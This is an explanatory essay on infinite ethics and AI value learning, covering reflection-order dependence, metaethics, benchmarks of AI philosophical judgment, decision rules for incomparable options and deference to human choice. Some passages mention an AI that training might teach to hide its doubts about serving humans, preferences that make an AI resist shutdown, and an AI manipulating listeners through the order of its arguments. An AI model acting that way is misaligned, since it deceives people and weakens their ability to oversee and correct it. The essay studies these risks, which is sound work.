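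On this view, a world where infinitely many people live in bliss forever, apart from one speck of dust in each person's eye, is only as good as a world where infinitely many people are tortured forever, apart from one lick of a lollipop each. An agent who held this view would even swap the bliss for a gamble that almost certainly leads to the torture, if the gamble included some chance of a world containing only a single, slightly happy lizard that lives forever. Carlsmith knows of nobody who accepts this view, and he finds it horrifying. People hope reflection will give them a consistent view that they can also live with.

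He tentatively favours expansionism, even though it violates both Pareto over people and full anonymity, and he shares the objection about moving happy planets closer together. So reflection can lead someone to give up both principles, and a person who has thought hard about the problem can still be unhappy with every answer.

Reflection might also have no natural end. The worlds discussed so far contain countably many locations, which is the smallest kind of infinity. Carlsmith expects that principles designed for such worlds will break down for larger infinities, such as a world with one person for every real number. New conclusions about infinite worlds could also change people's views about finite ones. For example, most philosophers think a person's position in space and time doesn't matter in itself, but someone who came to accept expansionism might start to doubt this. An AI therefore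 can't treat people's judgments about finite worlds as fixed and extrapolate only their judgments about infinite ones.

Some people may think the exercise is a mistake. David Manheim, who argued alongside Sandberg that no decision involves infinite value, commented on Carlsmith's essay that people already put too much effort into the topic. He sees no reason to care that his intuitions can be stretched to cover implausible cases. He compares the search for general principles to a machine-learning error described by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A program that has seen only small black cats may adopt a rule that excludes large grey cats and includes small black dogs. Carlsmith replied that physics might be wrong about the limits of our influence and that people do have intuitions about infinite cases. If Manheim kept his opinion after long reflection, his extrapolated preferences might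 include no rule for infinite worlds.

### Two people who start alike

Suppose Eva and Frank start with exactly the same beliefs, including strong Pareto and full anonymity, and both have unlimited time to think.

Eva first hears Askell's point that if everybody would be better off in one world, everybody has a reason to prefer it. This strengthens her belief in Pareto, so she drops full anonymity when she learns about Sparse and Dense. When she later hears about the infinite soccer team whose players can pass their shirts along after training, she answers that any player would still rather be on the trained team.

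Frank hears about the soccer team first. He becomes convinced that a world is exactly as good as a perfect copy of it, so he drops Pareto when he learns about Sparse and Dense. When he later hears Askell's point, he answers that a reason for each person to prefer a world is not a reason to call the world better. Eva and Frank have now heard the same arguments, and both hold consistent views and can explain where the other went wrong.

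A simple model shows when the order of the arguments matters. Suppose Eva and Frank both start with odds of 1 to 1 between the two principles, and each argument multiplies the odds in favour of its principle by 3. Both then end at 1 to 1, whatever the order. But suppose an argument multiplies the odds by only 2 when it opposes the principle the listener already favours, because the listener can answer part of it. Eva hears the argument for Pareto first, so her odds in favour of Pareto rise to 3 to 1 and then fall to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Frank hears the arguments in the opposite order and ends with a probability of 40%.

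Designers could call the weaker response a bias and remove it from the idealized Eva and Frank. Both would then be at even odds, leaving an AI no conclusion to follow. The weaker response is also not clearly a bias, because how much an example supports a principle can reasonably depend on what else a person accepts.

Their disagreement would affect ordinary decisions. In a world with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many neutral ones, turning a million neutral lives into good ones results in a reshuffling of the original world. Frank therefore thinks the change doesn't improve the world, but Eva thinks it does. They also disagree about how Clement and Stormy compare. Frank has to call them equally good, because each is a copy of the other with different people in the roles. Eva has to call them incomparable if she accepts Askell's other premises. Neither keeps the judgment that Clement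 is better, although both probably started with it.

In practice an AI might not even find two clear endpoints, because the result of reflection could depend on which books people read, whom they talked to and how much their minds changed. Letting people choose the procedure doesn't solve this, because they could disagree about that too, and might choose differently after more reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal would handle this variation by acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Eva and Frank can agree that 2, 2, 2, … is better than 1, 1, 1, …, but an AI most needs help with the cases where they disagree.

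### What the disagreement would mean

Whether Eva and Frank's disagreement is a failure depends on what moral judgments are about. Philosophers have three main answers.

| View | What makes a moral judgment correct | If Eva and Frank still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks | At least one of them is wrong |
| Constructivism | What people would accept after a suitable process of reflection | Each may be right from their own starting point, or there may be no correct answer |
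| Anti-realism | Nothing, though people still care about things | They care about different things |

For a realist, the theorems are discoveries that at least one of the conflicting principles is false, however obvious it seems, because facts can't contradict each other. The philosopher Michael Zhao explains in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* how a realist could decide which judgments to give up. Suppose we are confident that ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are wrong. If the duties to avoid them are unrelated, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong, and only one matches our judgments. If a single feature explains which acts are wrong and there are five candidates for it, there are only five patterns. Assuming that one of the five matches and that all patterns are equally likely under each theory, our judgments are about 200 times more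 probable if there is a single feature.

This is a reason to prefer simple theories, even when they contradict some of our intuitions. How strong a reason it is depends on how likely we thought a simple theory was to begin with and how much we trust the intuitions. Zhao contrasts W. D. Ross, who considered basic duties as evident as mathematical axioms, with Michael Huemer, who thinks many moral intuitions have a substantial chance of being false. A realist like Ross might reject a general principle in order to keep ranking Clement above Stormy, while one like Huemer might keep the principle and give up the ranking. So although realism implies that there is a right answer, it doesn't guarantee that everyone who reflects will find it.

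Realists also need a reason to trust intuitions about infinite worlds. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection favoured our moral intuitions because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Our ancestors never had to choose between infinite populations, so any accuracy in our intuitions about them would be a by-product. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how such arguments affect the main technical approaches to alignment. They favour a parliamentary approach, which gives several moral theories influence over decisions. A parliament could include both Eva's view and Frank's, but someone would have to decide how much weight each gets.

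Constructivists need reflection to have a definite result, even though they don't need intuitions to track independent facts. If the order of the arguments decides the outcome, the same starting point leads to two answers. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) raises this problem for a closely related view, on which what a person ought to do depends on what idealized versions of that person would want. He argues that there are too many of these ideal selves for them to give definite guidance, or even to give options that we can compare with one another. A constructivist could reasonably reply that only the points on which all the ideal selves agree are correct, but this probably leaves most of the disputed comparisons without an answer.

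Anti-realists have a different difficulty. Zhao argues that they may have no good reason to revise their judgments for the sake of a consistent or simple theory. (He counts constructivism as realism here because it allows for moral truths.) The obvious practical reason is that an inconsistent theory gives no clear instructions. Zhao answers that people usually make moral judgments quickly and easily without any theory, whereas a simple theory such as utilitarianism can require very difficult calculations. He adds that anti-realists can't use convenience to decide how many intuitions to give up for a simpler theory. Realists can at least ask which combination of theory and intuitions is more likely to be true.

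In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith argues that anti-realists still have to choose. He rejects realism himself, and his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Anti-realists were never trying to match an external standard, so infinity can't refute the standard and leave them with nothing to do.
2. They use ethics to make their choices more deliberate and coherent, and they care about some things that happen in infinite worlds.
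3. If they ignore the problem, something other than their own choices will determine what happens to those things.
4. If they act incoherently, they work against their own aims, and the losses can be infinite.

He concedes that nobody strictly has to do anything. People can ignore infinity, just as they can stay at home on election day, but then they can't influence what happens.

Carlsmith's argument partly answers Zhao. People may not need a theory for everyday promises and injuries, but they have no quick, confident judgment about how 1, 0, 1, 0, … compares with 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A program that has to choose between such options will choose somehow. Zhao's point about trade-offs still holds, though, because Carlsmith gives anti-realists a reason to drop one of the conflicting principles but no method for deciding which.

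### Methods that may be particular to humans

Carlsmith develops a related idea for AI in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). (He works at Anthropic but writes there only for himself.) He describes much of philosophy as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People start with intuitions about particular cases, look for principles that fit them, and revise both until they reach what philosophers call a reflective equilibrium. An AI faces the same task whenever it meets a situation unlike those in its training. Carlsmith considers four things plausible in many such situations:

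1. There is no objectively correct way to extend the concept.
2. People nevertheless care how the AI extends it.
3. They don't understand very well how they want this done.
4. The way they want it done is probably complicated and depends on accidents of human psychology.

His example is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case, but people can still want an AI to reason about it as they do. Teaching an AI to do so would then be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might end up with similar practices. Carlsmith adds that people could differ in their methods of reflection as well as in their values.

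All four premises could easily be true of infinite outcomes. Two equally rational species might agree on every theorem while one followed Eva and the other followed Frank. The first premise is the most controversial, since a realist would deny it. But even a realist should worry about an AI whose methods differ from ours, unless there is some way to tell whose methods are better.

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it, and says an AI needs both. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, because a superintelligence would know how people would extend their ethics. This supports the claim about predictability only where people's reflection has a definite result. If Eva's conclusion depends on what she happens to read first, an AI that understood her perfectly would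 still have several conclusions to choose from.

He considers disposition the main challenge, and training could make it worse. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it. An uncertain AI can't be sure that it ought to serve human values. If moral realism is true, for instance, the moral facts might conflict with what people want. Training that rewards an AI for being firmly loyal to humans might therefore suppress this line of thought, push the AI towards dogmatic anti-realism, or teach it to hide its doubts. One commenter suggests dividing the work between systems that do philosophy without seeing themselves as agents with values at stake and systems that follow instructions. It is unclear whether this division would hold, since a system that acts on philosophical conclusions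 needs some attitude towards them.

Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve all this before building advanced AI. An AI needs to extend concepts well enough only for the situations it meets, and it can often ask people. It can also recognize the worst misbehaviour, such as killing everyone, without subtle philosophy. He also points out that unclear cases often matter less. For example, if it is unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive, the pattern probably lacks much of what makes life valuable to us.

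That last point is little comfort in the case of infinite worlds. The people in Clement and Stormy are unusual only in their number and arrangement. They have ordinary happiness and misery, and nothing about them makes their lives matter less.

Asking people may not work either. Carlsmith's main example of urgent philosophy is manipulation. If an AI knows that a person will give one answer after one explanation of a question and a different answer after another, it can't ask the question without influencing the result. An AI that teaches people about infinite ethics would be in this position. It has to present the arguments in some order, and that order might determine whether its listeners end up like Eva or like Frank.

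### If philosophy stays hard

The computer engineer Wei Dai has long argued that problems of this kind make a good future less likely. His reasoning in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the premise that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He knows of five ways in which this could happen:

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
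2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AI.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before humanity settles space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. AI remains open to correction by its users, enough of whom care about philosophy to get the answers eventually, and nothing disastrous happens in the meantime.

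His other premise is that all five are difficult because of competition, coordination problems and the ways people's own values can go wrong. He concludes that the target AI developers have to hit is smaller than it might otherwise appear.

One commenter calls this an argument from lack of imagination, since there may be ways Dai hasn't thought of. Dai answers that when people work on a problem for years and every approach looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Another commenter asks whether we need to solve these problems fully or only well enough for a pretty good future. Dai grants a significant chance that solving them well enough is fairly easy, but he doesn't want to rely on luck.

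Infinite ethics clearly supports the claim that some questions are hard, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a good future depends on answering them. For acts with finite effects, such as distributing a vaccine, most of the proposed rules agree. The answers matter much more if people can affect infinitely many lives, or if an early decision about values becomes permanent.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is more optimistic than Dai. In their exchange about the post, he argues that an AI that accepts correction could help people with philosophy later, and that any approach that is promising now should be easier with that help. He also suspects that AI could narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so leave more room for improvement. Dai replies that understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical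 problem, so an AI that is weak at philosophy won't help much with it. He also expects companies to invest more in technical ability, because customers will pay for it. He wants an AI that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, since otherwise it might corrupt the people whose corrections it depends on. In a later interview, the research organization Forethought asked Dai whether a good future needs philosophical agreement, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

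### Grading an AI's philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, defends the optimistic view in detail in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal view written as a visiting scholar at Forethought. The blogger sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if such AIs didn't find them, they would probably come closer than humans.

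The argument has three premises. First, philosophy mostly needs no experiments, so AIs could make progress quickly. Second, humans already know many things they can't check directly, such as that stars still exist after they pass out of sight forever, even though evolution never selected humans for philosophical skill. An AI that people deliberately trained for it should therefore do better. Third, a world with advanced AI would have an enormous amount of intellectual labour available for designing better methods.

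The premise about human knowledge matters most, but its examples differ from the infinite cases. People infer that distant stars persist from well-tested physics, whereas no tested theory favours Pareto over full anonymity. The author also argues that if moral truth depends on our attitudes, AIs should find it easier to discover, because one can verify what we would care about in other circumstances. That is true only if our reflection has a definite result that someone can check.

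One of the two plans Bentham's Bulldog describes is the "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with the conclusions. Recognizing good philosophy is usually easier than producing it, so the AIs could become somewhat better than their graders. They would then grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the ladder would lead to several different conclusions. Eva and Frank are an example, since a fair grader could give both full marks.

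The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Which consequentialism?*. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different approaches to reasoning. For instance, some would put more weight on intuitions and others on simplicity. The developers would find out which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust that approach on philosophical questions.

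This is a sensible way to eliminate bad reasoners, but, as the author partly recognizes, getting the right moral view might depend on starting with the right intuitions, and a reasoner might succeed in other fields without having them. An AI that shares Eva's intuitions and one that shares Frank's could make the same predictions about eclipses, elections and prime numbers, and would then score equally however long the test ran.

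The author therefore suggests using several methods and trusting the results they agree on. Agreement would be good evidence if the methods were independent. But if all the AIs learned from the same human writing, they might agree because that writing contains more defences of Pareto than of full anonymity.

### Evidence from current models

Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. This is one reader's impression, and there are few measurements to check it against, because a test needs agreed answers and people disagree about the answers to philosophical questions.

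The closest available evidence concerns research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two model-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

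The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on other tasks. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different research questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

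On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance. The reader estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores. The test also concerns research, where a proposal's success or failure can eventually show who was right. Carlsmith points out that ethics offers no such result. People can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but not whether it is right.

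The experiment also offers weak evidence on whether discussion makes people agree. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68%, counting only judgments researchers were confident about, so part of the increase came from leaving out uncertain judgments. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can easily fix, while others were about how well a technique would work. Eva and Frank's disagreement is neither kind, because they have understood the same arguments and expect the same outcomes.

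Models do far better when there is a reliable way to check their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve long-open problems. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct mathematical answers, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language.

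Infinite ethics contains questions of both kinds. A computer could check the proof that strong Pareto contradicts full anonymity, and an AI that is good at mathematics could probably find which other principles are compatible much faster than people can. It might discover attractive combinations that nobody has considered. But Eva's view and Frank's are both consistent, so checking for consistency would not decide between them.

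## What to do with options that cannot be ranked

Suppose an AI can launch one of two ships, Aster or Briar. Each would start a settlement where one person is born every year, forever. The settlements would share no inhabitants, and nobody could recall a ship after launch. A good life is worth 1 and a miserable one −1. Aster's settlement would repeat a pattern of two good lives and then a miserable one. Briar's would start with 1,000 good lives, then alternate between good and miserable ones.

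If the AI has learned strong Pareto and Askell's other premises, the settlements are incomparable, because each contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many miserable ones. Under other rules, they can be compared.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strong Pareto with Askell's other premises | Incomparable |
| Full anonymity | Equally good |
| Overtaking | Aster is better, because its running total stays ahead after about 3,000 births |
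| Discounting by 1% a year | Briar is better, by about 100 to 34 |

The AI could also launch neither ship, but its values don't rank that option against the other two, so none of the three is best. If not existing counts as zero, launching neither is better than launching either one for infinitely many people and worse for infinitely many others.

### Launching either ship

Perhaps the AI may simply pick one, even by tossing a coin. If neither ship is worse than the other, nobody can complain that it chose the worse one. Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that people often cannot rank two goods, yet orthodox decision theory gives them no advice and treats them as irrational. They argue for changing the theory.

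Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. The AI's attitude to the ships is like the second case, because turning a million of Aster's miserable lives into good ones would improve Aster without making it comparable with Briar.

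That insensitivity exposes the AI to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it had at the start. Suppose the AI owns the Aster ship, and a dealer announces two offers in advance.

| Day | The AI has | The dealer offers | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Aster | Briar | Incomparable |
| Tuesday | Briar | Spoiled Aster, in which a million of the good lives are miserable | Incomparable |

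An AI that treats either of two incomparable options as permissible may accept both of the dealer's offers. It then ends up with the spoiled version of Aster, although it could have kept the original, which is better for a million people and worse for nobody. The dealer could even spoil every second good life on Aster. Infinitely many good lives would remain, so the spoiled ship would still be incomparable with Briar under Askell's premises, and two permissible trades would have ruined infinitely many lives.

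### Remembering what one passed up

Thornley replies that the AI doesn't have to take the second offer. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Aster on Monday, it refuses spoiled Aster on Tuesday and keeps Briar. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred spoiled Aster to Briar.

The policy could only cause trouble if the AI had passed up some option X and everything left was worse than X. Thornley's argument that this can't happen has three steps:

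1. Suppose the AI has passed up X, and Y and Z remain. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X.
2. The AI would be acting against its preferences only if it had to take Z although Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too.
3. So both remaining options are worse than X. An AI that knew the offers in advance and could predict its own later choices would have taken X when it had the chance.

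Sami Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, an agent picks from the plans it currently finds acceptable, excluding any that another of these plans beat at an earlier stage. He shows that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end of its decision tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. His decision trees have finitely many choice points, so the proofs don't cover an AI that trades forever.

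The reply succeeds against the dealer, but it makes the AI's choices depend on its history. An AI that started with Briar may swap it for spoiled Aster, but an AI with the same values that gave up Aster to get Briar must not, even though both face the same two futures. This is awkward for anyone who thinks only outcomes matter. The AI also has to remember everything it has turned down. If a copy takes over on Tuesday without a record of Monday's trade, the pump works again.

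The policy can also fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose the AI swaps Aster for Briar, and Briar then burns on the launch pad. If the only ships left are a lightly spoiled Aster and a badly spoiled one, the policy forbids both. The AI would have to stay on the ground, which its values don't favour, or break the policy. Thornley's guarantee assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face. He argues fairly that a loss caused by ignorance need not show a defect in the agent's preferences, but an AI deciding about an endless future will be ignorant of a great deal.

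People also disagree about whether an AI that follows such a rule still has incomplete preferences in any useful sense. After Monday's trade, it behaves as if it preferred Briar to spoiled Aster. With enough trades, it might come to act like an agent with a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling. He thinks that treating it as a change in preferences confuses what the agent may do with what it happens to do. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily. We can then predict where it is going, but its preferences haven't changed. He also proves that, when unforeseen options turn up, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far trammelling can complete the agent's preferences. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start. Whoever is right, the AI in the two-ship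 case avoids the sure loss and still has no reason to start with Aster rather than Briar.

### Gambles between incomparable outcomes

Uncertainty makes it harder to say which choices are permissible. Suppose a coin toss decided which ship is on the left and which is on the right, and the AI can't look inside. Somebody then improves a million lives on the ship on the left.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
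| Left ship | Improved Aster | Improved Briar |
| Right ship | Briar | Aster |

The left ship gives an even chance of improved Aster or improved Briar, while the right ship gives an even chance of plain Aster or plain Briar. That seems a decisive reason to choose the left ship. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between improved Aster and Briar, and if it landed tails, the choice is between improved Briar and Aster. Neither pair can be ranked, so the AI knows that it would be free to take the right ship if it could see the coin. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the chances should decide, so the AI has to take the left ship. On their view, the AI isn't always free to do what it would be free to do with full information.

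In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman also shows that Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, contradicts Negative Dominance when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. Negative Dominance is the principle, hard to deny, that if someone prefers one gamble to another, at least one possible result of the first must be better than at least one possible result of the second.

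Suppose infinitely many people are at welfare level 5, and a coin toss would raise either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered people to 7 and lower the others to 4. The toss would give everyone an expected level of 5.5. The usual way to keep Independence is to use a set of utility functions and prefer a gamble if its expected value is higher on all of them. With one utility function for each person's welfare, the toss is better than leaving everyone at 5. Yet neither result of the toss is better, since infinitely many people lose either way. An AI with incomplete preferences therefore has to give up Independence or accept gambles that cannot produce anything it prefers.

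### Completing the ranking by fiat

All these complications disappear if the AI has a complete ranking. It could simply adopt one, for example by putting Aster first because it comes first alphabetically. The ranking would be arbitrary, like the rule that drivers keep to the right, but it would be consistent and predictable, and no dealer could exploit it.

Even an arbitrary rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose the AI follows its learned values where they apply and otherwise chooses the ship that will be ready sooner. Spoiled Aster will be ready in one year, Briar in two and Aster in three.

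- Spoiled Aster beats Briar because it will be ready sooner.
- Briar beats Aster for the same reason.
- Aster beats spoiled Aster by strong Pareto.

The ranking is circular, which is worse than having no ranking. The AI prefers the ship it gets in each trade to the one it gives up, so a dealer could lead it around the circle and charge a fee every time. With only three ships, the AI can easily avoid circles by applying transitivity after each decision. For instance, if it ranks Briar above Aster, it must also rank Briar above spoiled Aster, because Aster ranks above spoiled Aster.

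Even a careful completion contradicts what the AI has learned. Askell's premises imply that neither Aster nor Briar is at least as good as the other, rather than leaving the comparison open, so an AI that ranks one higher has abandoned at least one premise without anyone deciding which. A rule that favours early starts would also favour them in every future the AI shapes, whereas a coin toss might favour different kinds of settlement on different occasions.

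Completing the ranking might also make an AI harder to control. Petersen's work grew out of Thornley's proposal for agents that are willing to be shut down, which depends on gaps in the agents' preferences. If an AI has no preference between certain futures in which people switch it off and futures in which they don't, it has less reason to resist. Designers who fill every gap for the sake of consistency could remove that safeguard.

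### Weighing rival theories

The AI could instead admit that it isn't sure of Askell's premises. It would assign a credence to each theory and choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average score, much as a cautious value learner averages over candidate utility functions. This seems more honest than a decree, because every theory that might be true affects the choice.

| Theory | Credence | Aster's value minus Briar's |
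|---|---|---|
| Discounting by 1% a year | 40% | −66 |
| Running totals without discounting | 1% | Grows without limit |
| Full anonymity | 9% | 0 |
| Askell's premises | 50% | No value |

Without the last row, discounting contributes 0.4 × −66 = −26.4, and the theory based on running totals contributes 1% of an infinite amount, which is infinite. So Aster wins, and it would still win if the AI's credence in that theory were one in a billion. This is fanaticism again, this time about theories, because anyone who persuades the AI to give slight credence to one theory with infinite stakes controls the decision. If a second such theory favoured Briar, the average would be infinity minus infinity, and the AI would have no answer.

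The AI could limit each theory's influence by rescaling its scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is always 1. Discounting would then favour Briar with a weight of 0.4, against 0.01 for Aster. But the result depends on which options the AI includes when it measures the gap. If it includes only the two ships, a theory on which Briar is better by a single life counts as heavily as one on which infinitely many lives are at stake. If it includes every option it might ever face, the gap is infinite on the undiscounted theory, and the million lives that a vaccine saves count for nothing on that theory's scale.

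The last row causes a different problem, since the AI has to enter a value in the average for a theory that doesn't provide one. If it leaves the entry undefined, the average is undefined too, and even a 1% credence in Askell's premises would block the decision when all the other theories ranked the same ship higher. If it enters zero, it treats the ships as equally good, which the premises deny. Entering zero also gives the premises no influence on the choice, so an AI that was 99% confident in them would launch whichever ship ranked higher on the remaining 1%.

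A moral parliament, the approach that Dale and Saad favour, replaces the average with a vote. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, here 40, 1, 9 and 50. On a simple vote, Briar wins by 40 to 1 with 59 abstentions, a much less fanatical result than averaging gives. But the usual reason for having a parliament rather than a referendum is that delegates can bargain. The one delegate who sees infinite stakes would give up its vote on every finite question to win this one. The 59 abstainers have nothing to lose by trading their votes on this question, since none of them thinks Briar is better. If they all trade, Aster wins by 60 to 40. Designers could forbid such deals, but then delegates would have no way to express how much is at stake according to their theories.

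### Keeping things as they are

An AI might refuse to make any change that it can't show is an improvement. This is a natural rule for irreversible projects, because people can launch a ship later but can't bring it back once it has left. The AI would leave both ships where they are. It would also be safe from the dealer, since it would never have swapped Aster for Briar.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that won't trade its anchovy pizza for mushroom, or its mushroom pizza for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he says he has changed his mind because incomplete preferences do imply a strategy that is worse than another available one.

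A change to the dealer's second offer shows the difficulty. The AI has Aster, and it can get improved Aster only by swapping Aster for Briar on Monday and Briar for improved Aster on Tuesday. An AI that accepts only improvements turns down Briar, so it never gets a ship that is better for a million people and worse for nobody. Petersen's rule would let it plan both trades together, so the loss comes from judging each trade separately, not from incompleteness alone. But an AI that plans this way no longer keeps to the status quo, because it will make intermediate changes that it can't call improvements.

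The status quo is also unclear. If an engineer has scheduled either Aster or Briar to leave automatically at midnight, doing nothing launches whichever one is on the schedule. Following the rule therefore leaves the decision to whoever wrote the schedule, who may have given it no thought.

The rule would also block many ordinary acts. On some views, the endless side effects of such acts make their outcomes incomparable, so an AI that refused every change it couldn't rank might refuse to distribute the vaccine. Restricting the rule to effects that the AI can predict would help, but the AI would then need a theory of gambles as well as a rule about defaults. On those same views, the permissive policy would allow the AI to withhold the vaccine whenever it liked.

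### Leaving the decision to people

In his essay on infinite ethics, Carlsmith concludes that taking the subject seriously means, for now, helping humanity reach a wise and capable future and letting our successors decide. He doesn't expect a few more papers to settle it. He thinks a real answer may need far better mathematics, physics and philosophy than we have, perhaps in terms that people today couldn't understand. He would be nervous about anyone who gave up pandemic prevention work for some infinite project. On this view, the AI should keep both ships in working order, launch neither and tell people what it has found.

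The best argument for waiting compares what waiting loses with what a mistake loses. If the AI launches Briar today and people later conclude that undiscounted running totals were right, the loss from not launching Aster grows without limit. Waiting a century and then launching Aster would leave its running total only about 33 behind that of an immediate launch. On the discounting view, waiting loses more. Briar is worth 100 today and Aster 34, so tossing a coin between them is worth 67. Waiting 40 years and then launching Briar is worth about the same, because 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67. So even someone who discounts should accept a delay of up to 40 years, if it is sure to bring the right answer and the alternative is to toss a coin.

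But the AI can't reach this conclusion from the values under which the ships are incomparable. If it waits, the result is a later Aster, a later Briar or no settlement at all. None of these is better than launching Aster now or launching Briar now, so under Negative Dominance the AI can't prefer waiting to either launch. Waiting makes sense only if the AI is less than certain of Askell's premises, regards its present values as unfinished and gives some weight to what people might come to think.

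Waiting is also a choice with consequences. If each year brings a 1% chance that an accident destroys both ships, they have about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the launch window closes in ten years, an AI that is still consulting in the eleventh has in effect chosen to launch neither ship. Carlsmith suspects that an agent in effect chooses for all its copies in an infinite universe. If so, those copies would wait too, which makes waiting even less neutral.

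The other objection is that the same theorems apply to the people the AI consults. They cannot produce a ranking that satisfies all of Askell's premises either, and long reflection might lead them to different answers. This objection is serious if the AI is asking people for evidence about which way of settling the question is better, but less so if it is asking them to decide. A city council can choose between two park designs without finding that one is better, and residents can accept the choice because the council had the authority to make it. People could likewise decide to give up a premise, or even to toss a coin. Their coin toss would be no better a guide than the AI's, but they could be held to account for it and would keep control of an irreversible decision.

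That authority is limited because the inhabitants of Aster and Briar, who have the most at stake, don't exist yet and can't be consulted. People today would also have to agree on who gets a vote and how long the discussion may last, and the AI could sway the voters by how it explained the options. Still, for two ships that can wait a few decades at little risk, deferral has a better case than the other policies. If the delay is dangerous, deferral fails and the AI needs one of the other policies.

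### What developers tell their models

The leading developers mostly favor deferral in their current guidance. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

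Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that comes close to the case of the two ships. According to the passage, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or "what future society should choose". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An AI guided by extrapolated preferences would therefore have to let people make the choice, even if it could predict that humanity would choose Aster after a thousand years of thought.

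Under the Spec, models should also support correction and shutdown, and treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should state its assumption or ask. In the Spec's example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

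The bank example has a right answer, which the user can find with a phone call. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are like this, with overdetermined answers that teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that the instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. If a user with authority over the ships said "launch Briar and don't worry about the rest", the side-effects instruction would no longer give the model a firm reason to hesitate, although others might. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. A model that followed this would not launch either ship on its own initiative.

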